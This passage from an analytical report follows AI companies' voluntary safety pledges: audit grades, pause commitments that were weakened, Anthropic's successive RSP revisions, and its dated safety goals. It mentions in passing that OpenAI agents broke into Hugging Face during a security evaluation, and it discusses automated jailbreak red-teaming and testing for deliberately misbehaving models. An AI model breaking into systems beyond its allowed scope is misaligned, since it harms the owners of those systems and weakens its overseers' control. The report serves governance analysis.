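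Two of the frameworks published just before the summit also contained conditions that were not in the Seoul promise. Meta limited its security protections to what was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The deadline did much more to get frameworks published than to make them good. Both companies published on time, but their conditions left them room to do less than they had promised at Seoul.

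This is to be expected when a deadline covers only the measurable part of a commitment. Anyone can check at the deadline whether a framework exists, but judging whether its thresholds are strict enough takes expertise and time, and the signatories had not agreed on a test for that.

### Four weakened promises to pause

A company's safety framework can get worse after it is published. The broadest recent audit is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Their evidence ran up to 3 June 2026 and included company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

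Anthropic came first with a C+, a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The main finding about the companies' promises was that four of them had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

| Company | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), it replaced a commitment to pause alone with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do |
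| OpenAI | In its revised Preparedness Framework (2025), it allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system |
| Google DeepMind | In later versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, it in effect dropped the pause commitments of earlier versions |
| Meta | It retreated from pause commitments in its safety framework |

The evidence for these entries is uneven. Anthropic's change was public and much discussed, while the judgements on the other three companies come from a single reviewer, according to the Future of Life Institute's section on safety frameworks. Unlike most claims about safety practices, these judgements can be checked by comparing the old and new versions of the frameworks.

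OpenAI's clause shows how a company can weaken a promise without breaking it. Adding the clause didn't remove any safeguard, and OpenAI could go years without using it. But anyone relying on the promise must now trust both that OpenAI will keep its safeguards in place and that no rival will release something dangerous enough to give it a reason to relax them. If several leading developers have such clauses, a single careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute warns that this encourages a race to the bottom.

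Han and colleagues' model suggests a more favourable reading, because the successful developers in it also made their promises conditional on what others did. A rival that expects OpenAI to match it has less to gain by cutting corners, because it won't stay ahead for long. But OpenAI, unlike those developers, would have to judge for itself whether a rival's system was high-risk, when deciding that it was would make OpenAI's own work easier. OpenAI would then face pressure that could distort its assessment of the rival's model, much as Anthropic once did when assessing its own models.

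The reviewers also doubted that anyone at the companies could enforce a pause. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such risks. It remained unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Thresholds were still rarely quantitative, more than a year after The Midas Project complained that they were vague. A promise to stop at a threshold is weak if the company can dispute where the threshold is and the people who want to launch make the final decision.

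### Grades that hardly moved

The overall scores barely reflect the weakened pledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.67 in December, and the next edition gave it 2.66 in July, after the company had withdrawn its commitment to pause. The scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also changed by less than a tenth of a point. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade for any framework.

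This is consistent, because safety frameworks are one of six areas, and a policy can still be the best available after its owner has weakened it. But anyone who followed only the scores would have missed one of the year's most disputed changes. Small differences in score also mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions.

The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's grading approach penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to Mistral's grade, but it has much less bearing on whether four other companies weakened their pause commitments.

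A more serious limitation, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't verify most of what companies report, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, which received the worst scores in the White House study, because companies rarely disclose this. In the July edition, OpenAI received the highest grade for testing its models for risks. That same month, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The grade may still have been fair, since a company can test more than its rivals and have a worse accident, but outsiders could not have used it to predict which company would have trouble.

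The reviewers noted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use of the model inside the company. The White House commitments concern testing before public release, so a company could keep that promise and still run an untested model on its own systems for some time.

### What companies would have done anyway

Even if companies had kept every promise, that wouldn't show that the promises changed their behavior. For example, every company in the White House study reports what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Reporting capabilities advertises the models, so companies have a reason to do it without a promise to the president.

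The study may also have given some companies points for things they did before they signed. The researchers used an AI search tool to look for extra evidence and asked it what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first seven companies signed in late July of that year and Apple signed a year later. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, and the study has no comparison group of companies that never signed.

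Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they have done to keep it and what they would have done without it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to its actions. A company could exaggerate in such a report, but it would at least be making specific claims that employees and outside testers could dispute.

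The nine companies in the 2026 index allow a crude comparison between those that signed the Seoul promise and those that didn't. Seven signed, while Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on METR's list of signatories. By the summer of 2026, five of the seven signatories had published a framework, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had. This suggests that signing may have helped, though the other two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no framework more than a year after the due date.

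The five companies with frameworks are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The first three had written theirs before the Seoul summit, so Meta and xAI are the only companies in the index that may have written their first framework because of the promise. Both published around the due date, but The Midas Project judged that neither had fully kept the promise. By 2026 all five also had legal reasons to have a framework, and the Future of Life Institute connects their recent updates with approaching deadlines in American and European law.

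## How Anthropic's pause commitment worked and why it was withdrawn

Audits like these show what a company published, but not how a promise affected the people who had to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best case for studying those effects because the company keeps the old versions online with a log of changes, several employees have argued about the policy in public, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite, has described at length how earlier versions affected the company's work.

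### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) limited its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy required stronger protections for more capable models, in numbered steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them.

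In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. It also said that it was adopting the measures unilaterally, but its main reason for withdrawing the commitment in 2026 was that it couldn't act alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the procedure in its most developed form. Staff first ran quick tests to find out whether a new model was notably more capable than the last fully tested model. If it was, they had to show that it was still well below every danger threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even without proof of danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

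If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could use a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If no stopgap was adequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any new model that turned out to be at least as capable as the one it couldn't yet secure. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher measures.

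Anthropic could continue training once the ASL-3 security standard was in place, even if the defences against misuse were not. The definition of that standard therefore largely determined when the company would have to stop.

### A wider escape clause

The first RSP had an exception under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone intervened, and AI would help them intervene.

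The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

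The exception no longer required a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. An ordinary competitor in a hurry might be enough, and a race between several companies is fairly likely to produce one. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's old commitments were conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote on page 13, while the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models was in the document's first sentence, so it isn't surprising that more people remembered the promise.

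METR recommended a stricter exception in 2023. A developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying. It would then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception included the lobbying and an acknowledgement of risk, but didn't require the company to exhaust the alternatives first.

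Anthropic rewrote the policy without ever using the clause. Karnofsky says that waiting to use it might have been reasonable, but he leaned against it. He expected invoking it to draw little reaction, rather than the useful public alarm many people imagined, because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. If the public didn't react, other developers would learn that a company can scrap its commitments when they become inconvenient and nobody will mind. This is only a prediction, since no developer has tried it.

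### Shortfalls in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls, including the evaluation that finished three days late. Staff had also replaced the tests of autonomous ability that the policy specified. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, which was a sixfold gap in scale between a model that passed and one that might be dangerous.

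The delay was the least serious of these. Leaving out the standard techniques can make a model look weaker than it is, which a test for dangerous capabilities should avoid. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and said it had started to track such gaps.

Anthropic then changed the rules it had failed to meet. In version 2.0, it lengthened the interval between tests. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of evaluation wasn't precise enough to support one, and replaced the specified tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. The ability to replicate autonomously, previously a trigger for stronger safeguards, became a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing.

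Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and the same version also added a threshold for automated AI research and required written reports on each assessment. But a company that writes its own rules can more easily conclude that a rule was badly designed after failing to meet it, and outsiders had little evidence to dispute Anthropic's reasons.

### The security standard of May 2025

Anthropic had originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited this promise when a critic complained that the policy was unclear about stopping. Version 2.1 of the policy dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, as Anthropic's models approached ASL-3. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and it promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The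 new version also named two higher thresholds that would call for ASL-4 protections, but according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined those protections.

Anthropic made the other change on 14 May 2025, in a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard concerned the theft of model weights, and until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people with standing access to the systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access.

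Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections the same month. The policy that took effect on 14 May still placed all its models under the older ASL-2 standard, so the activation probably came less than three weeks after the policy change.

Anthropic explains the change in the log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The ASL-3 standard was meant to stop large numbers of amateurs from getting help with weapons, and they would be more likely to get it from a widely shared jailbreak than from a stolen model. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so the company judged that those employees added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable for the most likely danger, but less convincing for an insider who publishes the weights, because anyone could then run the model without safeguards.

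Karnofsky's testimony makes the timing look worse. He says some people at Anthropic thought the standard required protection against even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had, while others thought it required less. He believes the company probably meets the lower bar even without its limits on how fast data can leave its network, which were a major focus of the security work. Anthropic removed the more demanding reading from the policy shortly before declaring that it had met the standard.

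The change may have been justified, but one would also expect it if an approaching requirement had pressured Anthropic to redefine "done". Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by narrowing the standard a year earlier.

### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the RSP as his main job, and started pushing for the rewrite the next month. In 2023, he had hoped that such policies would push companies to work on safeguards, give governments practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. A long voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

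The clearest success he reports is the work on jailbreak resistance. Researchers prioritized filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the pressure the policy created. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work.

Publishing a report also helped. When Anthropic activated the protections, it explained publicly why it thought they were good enough. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged changes that increased risk without forbidding them outright. This small audience cost seems to have worked because it applied to ordinary decisions as they came up.

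Work on the next safety level, ASL-4, went badly. The level seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps resisting their jailbreaks as well. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in the time available without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be nearly the same. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. They no longer had the urgency they had brought to ASL-3.

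These thresholds also put pressure on the company's findings about risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have badly damaged Anthropic and, in his view, done little to benefit the public.

One published decision fits his account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

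This looks suspicious, but crossing AI R&D-4 would not have required a pause, because the ASL-3 security it called for was already in place. The other requirement was a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and the company published a report on much the same subject anyway. Anthropic could therefore be cautious about this threshold without having to pause. At the higher thresholds, where caution might have meant stopping, a subjective assessment would have come under far more pressure.

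### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky says public goals should be "robustly beneficial" as well as ambitious but achievable, meaning that a goal should still look like a good use of effort later on. He worries that Anthropic's focus on the theft of model weights led it to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it from a wider range of attacks. He also wonders whether strong jailbreak resistance on a few topics is better than moderate resistance on many. He adds that people tend to satisfy the letter rather than the spirit of a requirement they find unreasonable.

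The old policy couldn't easily pass these tests because Anthropic had set its goals by asking what it would take to make the risk low. For the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether they thought they could do it, and whether they might later wish they had spent the time on something else.

Setting achievable goals is a sensible way to plan work, but a company could meet all of them and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. To address this, Anthropic separately publishes recommendations for what it thinks safety would require, so that anyone can see the gap between those and its own goals. Under the old policy, a large enough gap was supposed to make the company pause.

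Karnofsky also acknowledges that the new policy doesn't require a roadmap to be any good, and that a company that copied the policy could comply while doing almost nothing. He hopes outsiders will compare what different companies publish and put pressure on those that fall behind.

### How far to believe him

Karnofsky led the rewrite, so he has a stake in the claim that the old policy distorted people's judgement. But he also admits things that few companies would want to publicise. He says that Anthropic was responsible for a misleading impression of its own commitments, that staff disagreed about what a central security standard meant, and that basic security may have suffered.

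People usually give extra weight to a statement that hurts the speaker. Most of these admissions hurt Anthropic but help Karnofsky's case for changing the policy, so they deserve only some of that extra weight. He also credits the old policy for the work on jailbreaks, which is more persuasive in one respect because he was trying to replace the policy and had a reason to play down its successes. But he also needs that success to argue that public goals can work without the threat of a pause.

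Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thinks the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics", according to Mowshowitz. Thomas isn't an independent witness, given his job and his preference for the new policy, but he was unusually willing to criticise Anthropic's conduct and his own.

Karnofsky's assurance that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls under this pressure is the least reliable part of his testimony. He may well believe it, but such pressure can affect people without their noticing. An outsider with access to the internal assessments could check. The old policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but it covered only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

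### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic won't train or deploy it | Anthropic will delay only in certain competitive situations |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept as a minimum |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest AI research threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
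| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, close to the higher of the old two |
| Public assessment of risk | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Outside review | A yearly check of procedures | The same, plus review of Risk Reports in narrow circumstances |

The new policy kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and the anonymous channel for reporting violations. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the policy.

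Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay, which are easy to overlook. It will delay development and deployment if it has, or will imminently have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic makes a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic also promises to match their protections and to delay until it does.

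This resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, but real developers can't directly see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Karnofsky points out that it is hard to know even which models rivals use internally. He describes these clauses as signals of intent, with fairly small benefits and downsides.

Williams and Freund notice a more basic reversal. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to similar safeguards with perfect information, but when nobody is sure what competitors are doing, the new rule favours going ahead, whereas the old one favoured caution.

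If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because competitors pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The old escape clause included a similar requirement, so part of it remains as a reporting rule.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fourth update in less than five months.

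### The case that Anthropic broke its word

The critics mostly don't want Anthropic to go back to the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz says essentially nobody wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. The critics complain that Anthropic gained trust from a promise it should have known it might not keep, and now has to accept the consequences of breaking it.

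Habryka's evidence is the most specific. When he asked employees about an earlier impression that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, they told him that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some said they were aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Karnofsky considered that goal out of reach, and version 3.0 turned it into a recommendation.

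In a written exchange, a critic objected that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Habryka thinks the critic was right, because pausing ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea. Hubinger answers that he had said only that the policy set clear conditions, not that the company would never change them. That is a fair reading of his words, but someone who asks when a company will pause probably also wants to know that it might change the policy first.

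According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, which stood at about 0% by April 2026. If a senior employee sincerely expected the policy to bind, it was understandable that outsiders believed it would.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. The last charge is the most serious because, if true, the promise harmed people who never relied on it.

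In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, though he thought that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He thought employees had probably sometimes dismissed critics this way, but considered the Hubinger exchange a bad example. He disputed the charge about regulation, saying that Anthropic had meant to show that if-then rules worked so that governments could adopt them. He conceded that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its employees, including himself, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism.

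He also said that staff had wide access to early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic published a version that still opened with the old commitment. Outsiders were relying on the promise while people inside the company debated whether to drop it. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved the change only very recently, but Anthropic could have said publicly during the debate that the commitment was under review.

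Mowshowitz sees the episode as part of a pattern. Many people, including him, had believed that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities, and the company did little to correct them before building some of the most capable models in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and says that, as far as he can recall, every AI company that has promised to do something safe and expensive later has broken the promise when the time came. His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google for less than others had offered because Google promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky is generalising from memory, but Anthropic's record is consistent with his claim, since the company withdrew its most expensive promise before it came due.

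The simplest objection is that a promise is useful because it is supposed to hold even when the company would prefer to do something else. If Anthropic may rewrite the RSP whenever it changes its mind, Habryka argues, the company should have called it an internal document published for transparency. He and Mowshowitz now want employees to say that Anthropic "intends" to follow its policy and to stop using the word "commitment".

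### Karnofsky's replies

Habryka makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he found clear and consistent. This helps Karnofsky's credibility, but it also suggests that the people who gave outsiders the strongest assurances understood the policy differently from Karnofsky, who later rewrote it.

Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. The rewrite took about a year of hard work, and he wishes it had been faster. A process that takes months does give a promise some credibility, because the company can't quietly drop it in the week before a launch. But smaller changes can still be made just before they matter, as the narrowing of the security standard shows.

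His broader reply is that people should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, and not presume that loosening a commitment is wrong. Otherwise, he argues, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first RSP if he had known that outsiders would treat it as sacred. This is a real problem, because punishing a company heavily for revising a promise gives every other company a reason to promise very little.

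Mowshowitz answers that the anger was what enforced the commitment. If outsiders judge every revision only on its merits, a company loses nothing by changing a promise as long as it has a decent argument, which clever people can usually supply. Developers could reduce the conflict by saying in advance what evidence would justify a change and how much notice they would give. METR's proposed exception did part of this, since it would have required a developer to say openly that its work was no longer safe.

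Karnofsky also thinks a lone pause would probably have backfired, because Anthropic would have looked alarmist and at least some competitors would have treated the pause as an opportunity. He has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks pausing would be right, but he isn't confident enough to turn them into a rule. Nobody can hold the company to the document while it stays private. He doubts that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and the pauses of August 2026 lasted only weeks.

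He wanted to make the change before the company reached a threshold that would force it to choose. Revising at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to competitors. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early is more honest than making it quietly before a release.

### GovAI's change of mind

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the pause commitment. They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have created distorting pressure. They preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and offer something in exchange.

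They think Anthropic's Risk Reports are valuable because they cover some models that the company uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. No other frontier developer did this in a structured way. The ASL-3 protections also remained in place, so the change affected only future safeguards.

Williams and Freund's argument depends heavily on assuming that Anthropic wouldn't have paused. If there was a reasonable chance that it would have, the public lost that chance when Anthropic withdrew the commitment. They accept that the old commitment raised the reputational cost of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. They also accept that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report that finds the risk unacceptable but still defends the release won't cause the same reaction.

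They remain worried that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also think Anthropic isn't following its own logic, because if only collective action can keep the risk low, the company should push harder for regulation than it has. In their view, it could also have made more promises that don't depend on competitors and would have been relatively little burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models.

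Williams and Freund's other main concern is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. The policy requires an outside review only if a report both covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and leaves out information a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist for this work. Williams and Freund reply that a firm commitment to use outside reviewers would encourage people to set up such organisations.

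Anthropic has since moved a little in this direction. According to the company, version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. Someone other than Anthropic's executives can now start a review, although the trust doesn't have to request one.

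## Dated safety promises followed to their due dates

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is probably the largest public set of dated safety promises. The company keeps the original wording of each goal and a log of changes, so anyone can compare what it promised with what it later claimed.

The goals aren't binding, but in version 3.0 of its policy Anthropic agreed to set new goals when it meets one, and to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it.

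### Twelve goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the goals the company has finished, changed or dropped, and the current Roadmap lists the rest. Outsiders can partly check the archive against six of the original dates, which Mowshowitz wrote down soon after the Roadmap came out, and all six match. The table shows where each goal stood in late November 2026.

| Goal | Original date | Changes | Outcome | Who judged it |
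|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, with two projects | Anthropic |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March, with no new dated goal afterwards | Anthropic, on an internal report |
| Study of work under extreme security, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without physical security | Anthropic |
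| Policy proposals on AI risk | 1 July 2026 | None | Met in June | Anthropic, on a public document |
| Prototype for tracing outputs to a model's weights | 30 September 2026 | New name after the due date | Met | Anthropic |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | New wording on 10 July | Retired on 19 October | Anthropic |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October | Anthropic, on an unpublished comparison |
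| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 (set in October) | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 (set in October) | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| General security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Open | Nobody yet |

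### A report that led to no new date

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which reassures them that sensitive information is safe. If every customer had it, the company would find it much harder to detect misuse. In February it promised to finish an internal analysis of the problem by 1 April and to set new Roadmap goals based on it. The detailed version of the goal only required Anthropic, within six weeks of finishing the report, to publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't.

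Staff sent the report to the company's leaders on 29 March, three days early. On 5 May, within the six weeks, Anthropic announced that it would not set a new goal. It had started a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and it thought that "other internal processes" would keep the work going without a public date.

This fulfilled the detailed wording of the promise but not the summary above it. The explanation is also a little awkward, since the Roadmap is supposed to act as a forcing function, though this project may not have needed that pressure. But changes to data retention affect paying customers directly, so this was one of the goals whose next step was most likely to lose the company business. Outsiders now have no date by which to expect that step, and they can't read the report.

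### Policy proposals that arrived early

The next goal was a set of "ambitious policy proposals" for managing AI risks, due on 1 July. Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting this goal, and *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) covered the framework on 10 June, three weeks before the deadline. Anthropic didn't record the goal as complete until 8 July, so anyone who checked the Roadmap on the due date would have wrongly concluded that it was late.

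The goal referred to managing risks "globally", but Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government, while arguing that many of its principles apply elsewhere. This narrowing seems fairly minor, but Anthropic didn't mention it when it graded the goal.

It also promised in July to set another policy goal, and published two on 19 October. It followed the rule that a finished goal leads to a new one in this case, after a gap of more than three months, but not for data retention.

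### A security study that moved

One of the two experimental security projects was to study what Anthropic's daily work would be like under extreme security. Staff would simulate isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical protections on a very small scale, and find out how much productivity the company would lose. The first phase required only a list of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 2 April, Anthropic set a date of 15 May for this phase.

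On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September. It wanted the same people to work on its general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety in the next few months. It also admitted that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

The reason is plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can test it yet, because the general improvements aren't due until July 2027. The new date was at least consistent with Anthropic's February goal, which gave each project six months to produce a working answer to its main questions. Anthropic then misprinted the new date as 15 September in the main text of the Roadmap and logged the correction on 29 July.

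On 19 October the company announced it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the study. Staff had listed the necessary controls and begun introducing them. They had focused mostly on building prototype environments and running real workloads in them, and left physical security aside in favour of other work.

In one respect this was more than Anthropic had promised, since the first phase required only a list and an analysis. The physical protections were in the description of the whole study. But Anthropic itself decides which parts count as "substantive", and it decided this after seeing which parts it had finished. On the same day it added the physical security of its data centres to the general improvements, so it evidently didn't consider the subject unimportant.

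The study also seems to have changed Anthropic's view of isolated networks. In May, the company doubted that they would be practical soon, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic had reserved the right to drop the project after the first phase, and a busy team with sceptical managers might easily have let the study lapse in May. The public date is one possible reason the study continued.

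For the other experimental project, staff were to build a prototype that could show which model's weights had produced a given output, so that the company would notice if an attacker had altered a model. Anthropic reported that the prototype worked on its production systems and that it now signs all its internal model traffic. The system had already caught one harmless fault. The company dropped the original name, "provable inference", because it decided that a formal proof was only one of several ways to get the assurance it wanted. That is a sensible engineering choice, but it also makes the original target less demanding.

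### Twenty-four comparisons

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to do this through a bug bounty, which rewards people who find jailbreaks. Its goal for 1 January 2027 was to have an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty's participants combined. It said in advance that it would judge success by writing a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

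Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. For each of eight questions about biological weapons that the filters should block, and each of three generations of the filters, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

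Luck can't plausibly explain these 24 results. They aren't independent, because a trick that beats one generation of a filter may well beat the next. But even if only the eight questions counted, a system no better than the best humans would win all eight by chance about once in 256 tries.

It is less certain that the comparison measured what Anthropic had promised. Comparing the system with the best single submission is a demanding test of quality, but it doesn't measure variety. A crowd of hundreds might find forty different weaknesses while the automated system finds one excellent attack and uses it repeatedly. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covered only biological ones. It is also unclear whether staff developed the system on the same eight questions. Anthropic plans to publish a more detailed account, which could settle these points.

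In February, Anthropic wrote that it had only "moderate confidence" in this goal and described it as a research problem whose progress was hard to predict. An early finish can also mean that a goal was too easy, but because Anthropic recorded its uncertainty beforehand, this early finish is better evidence of good work than it would otherwise be.

### The goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's Constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. Under the goal due on 1 October, Anthropic would keep the public version up to date and regularly check a sample of its training data against it. It would also assess each major model's behaviour, partly through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were safe, probably by testing whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately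 trained to misbehave.

The first change came in July, when Anthropic replaced its promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes with a promise to do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. The company called this a clarification, but the 90 days now start later, because the model has to be trained before it is deployed. A fair defence is that the old text still describes the models in use until a new one replaces them.

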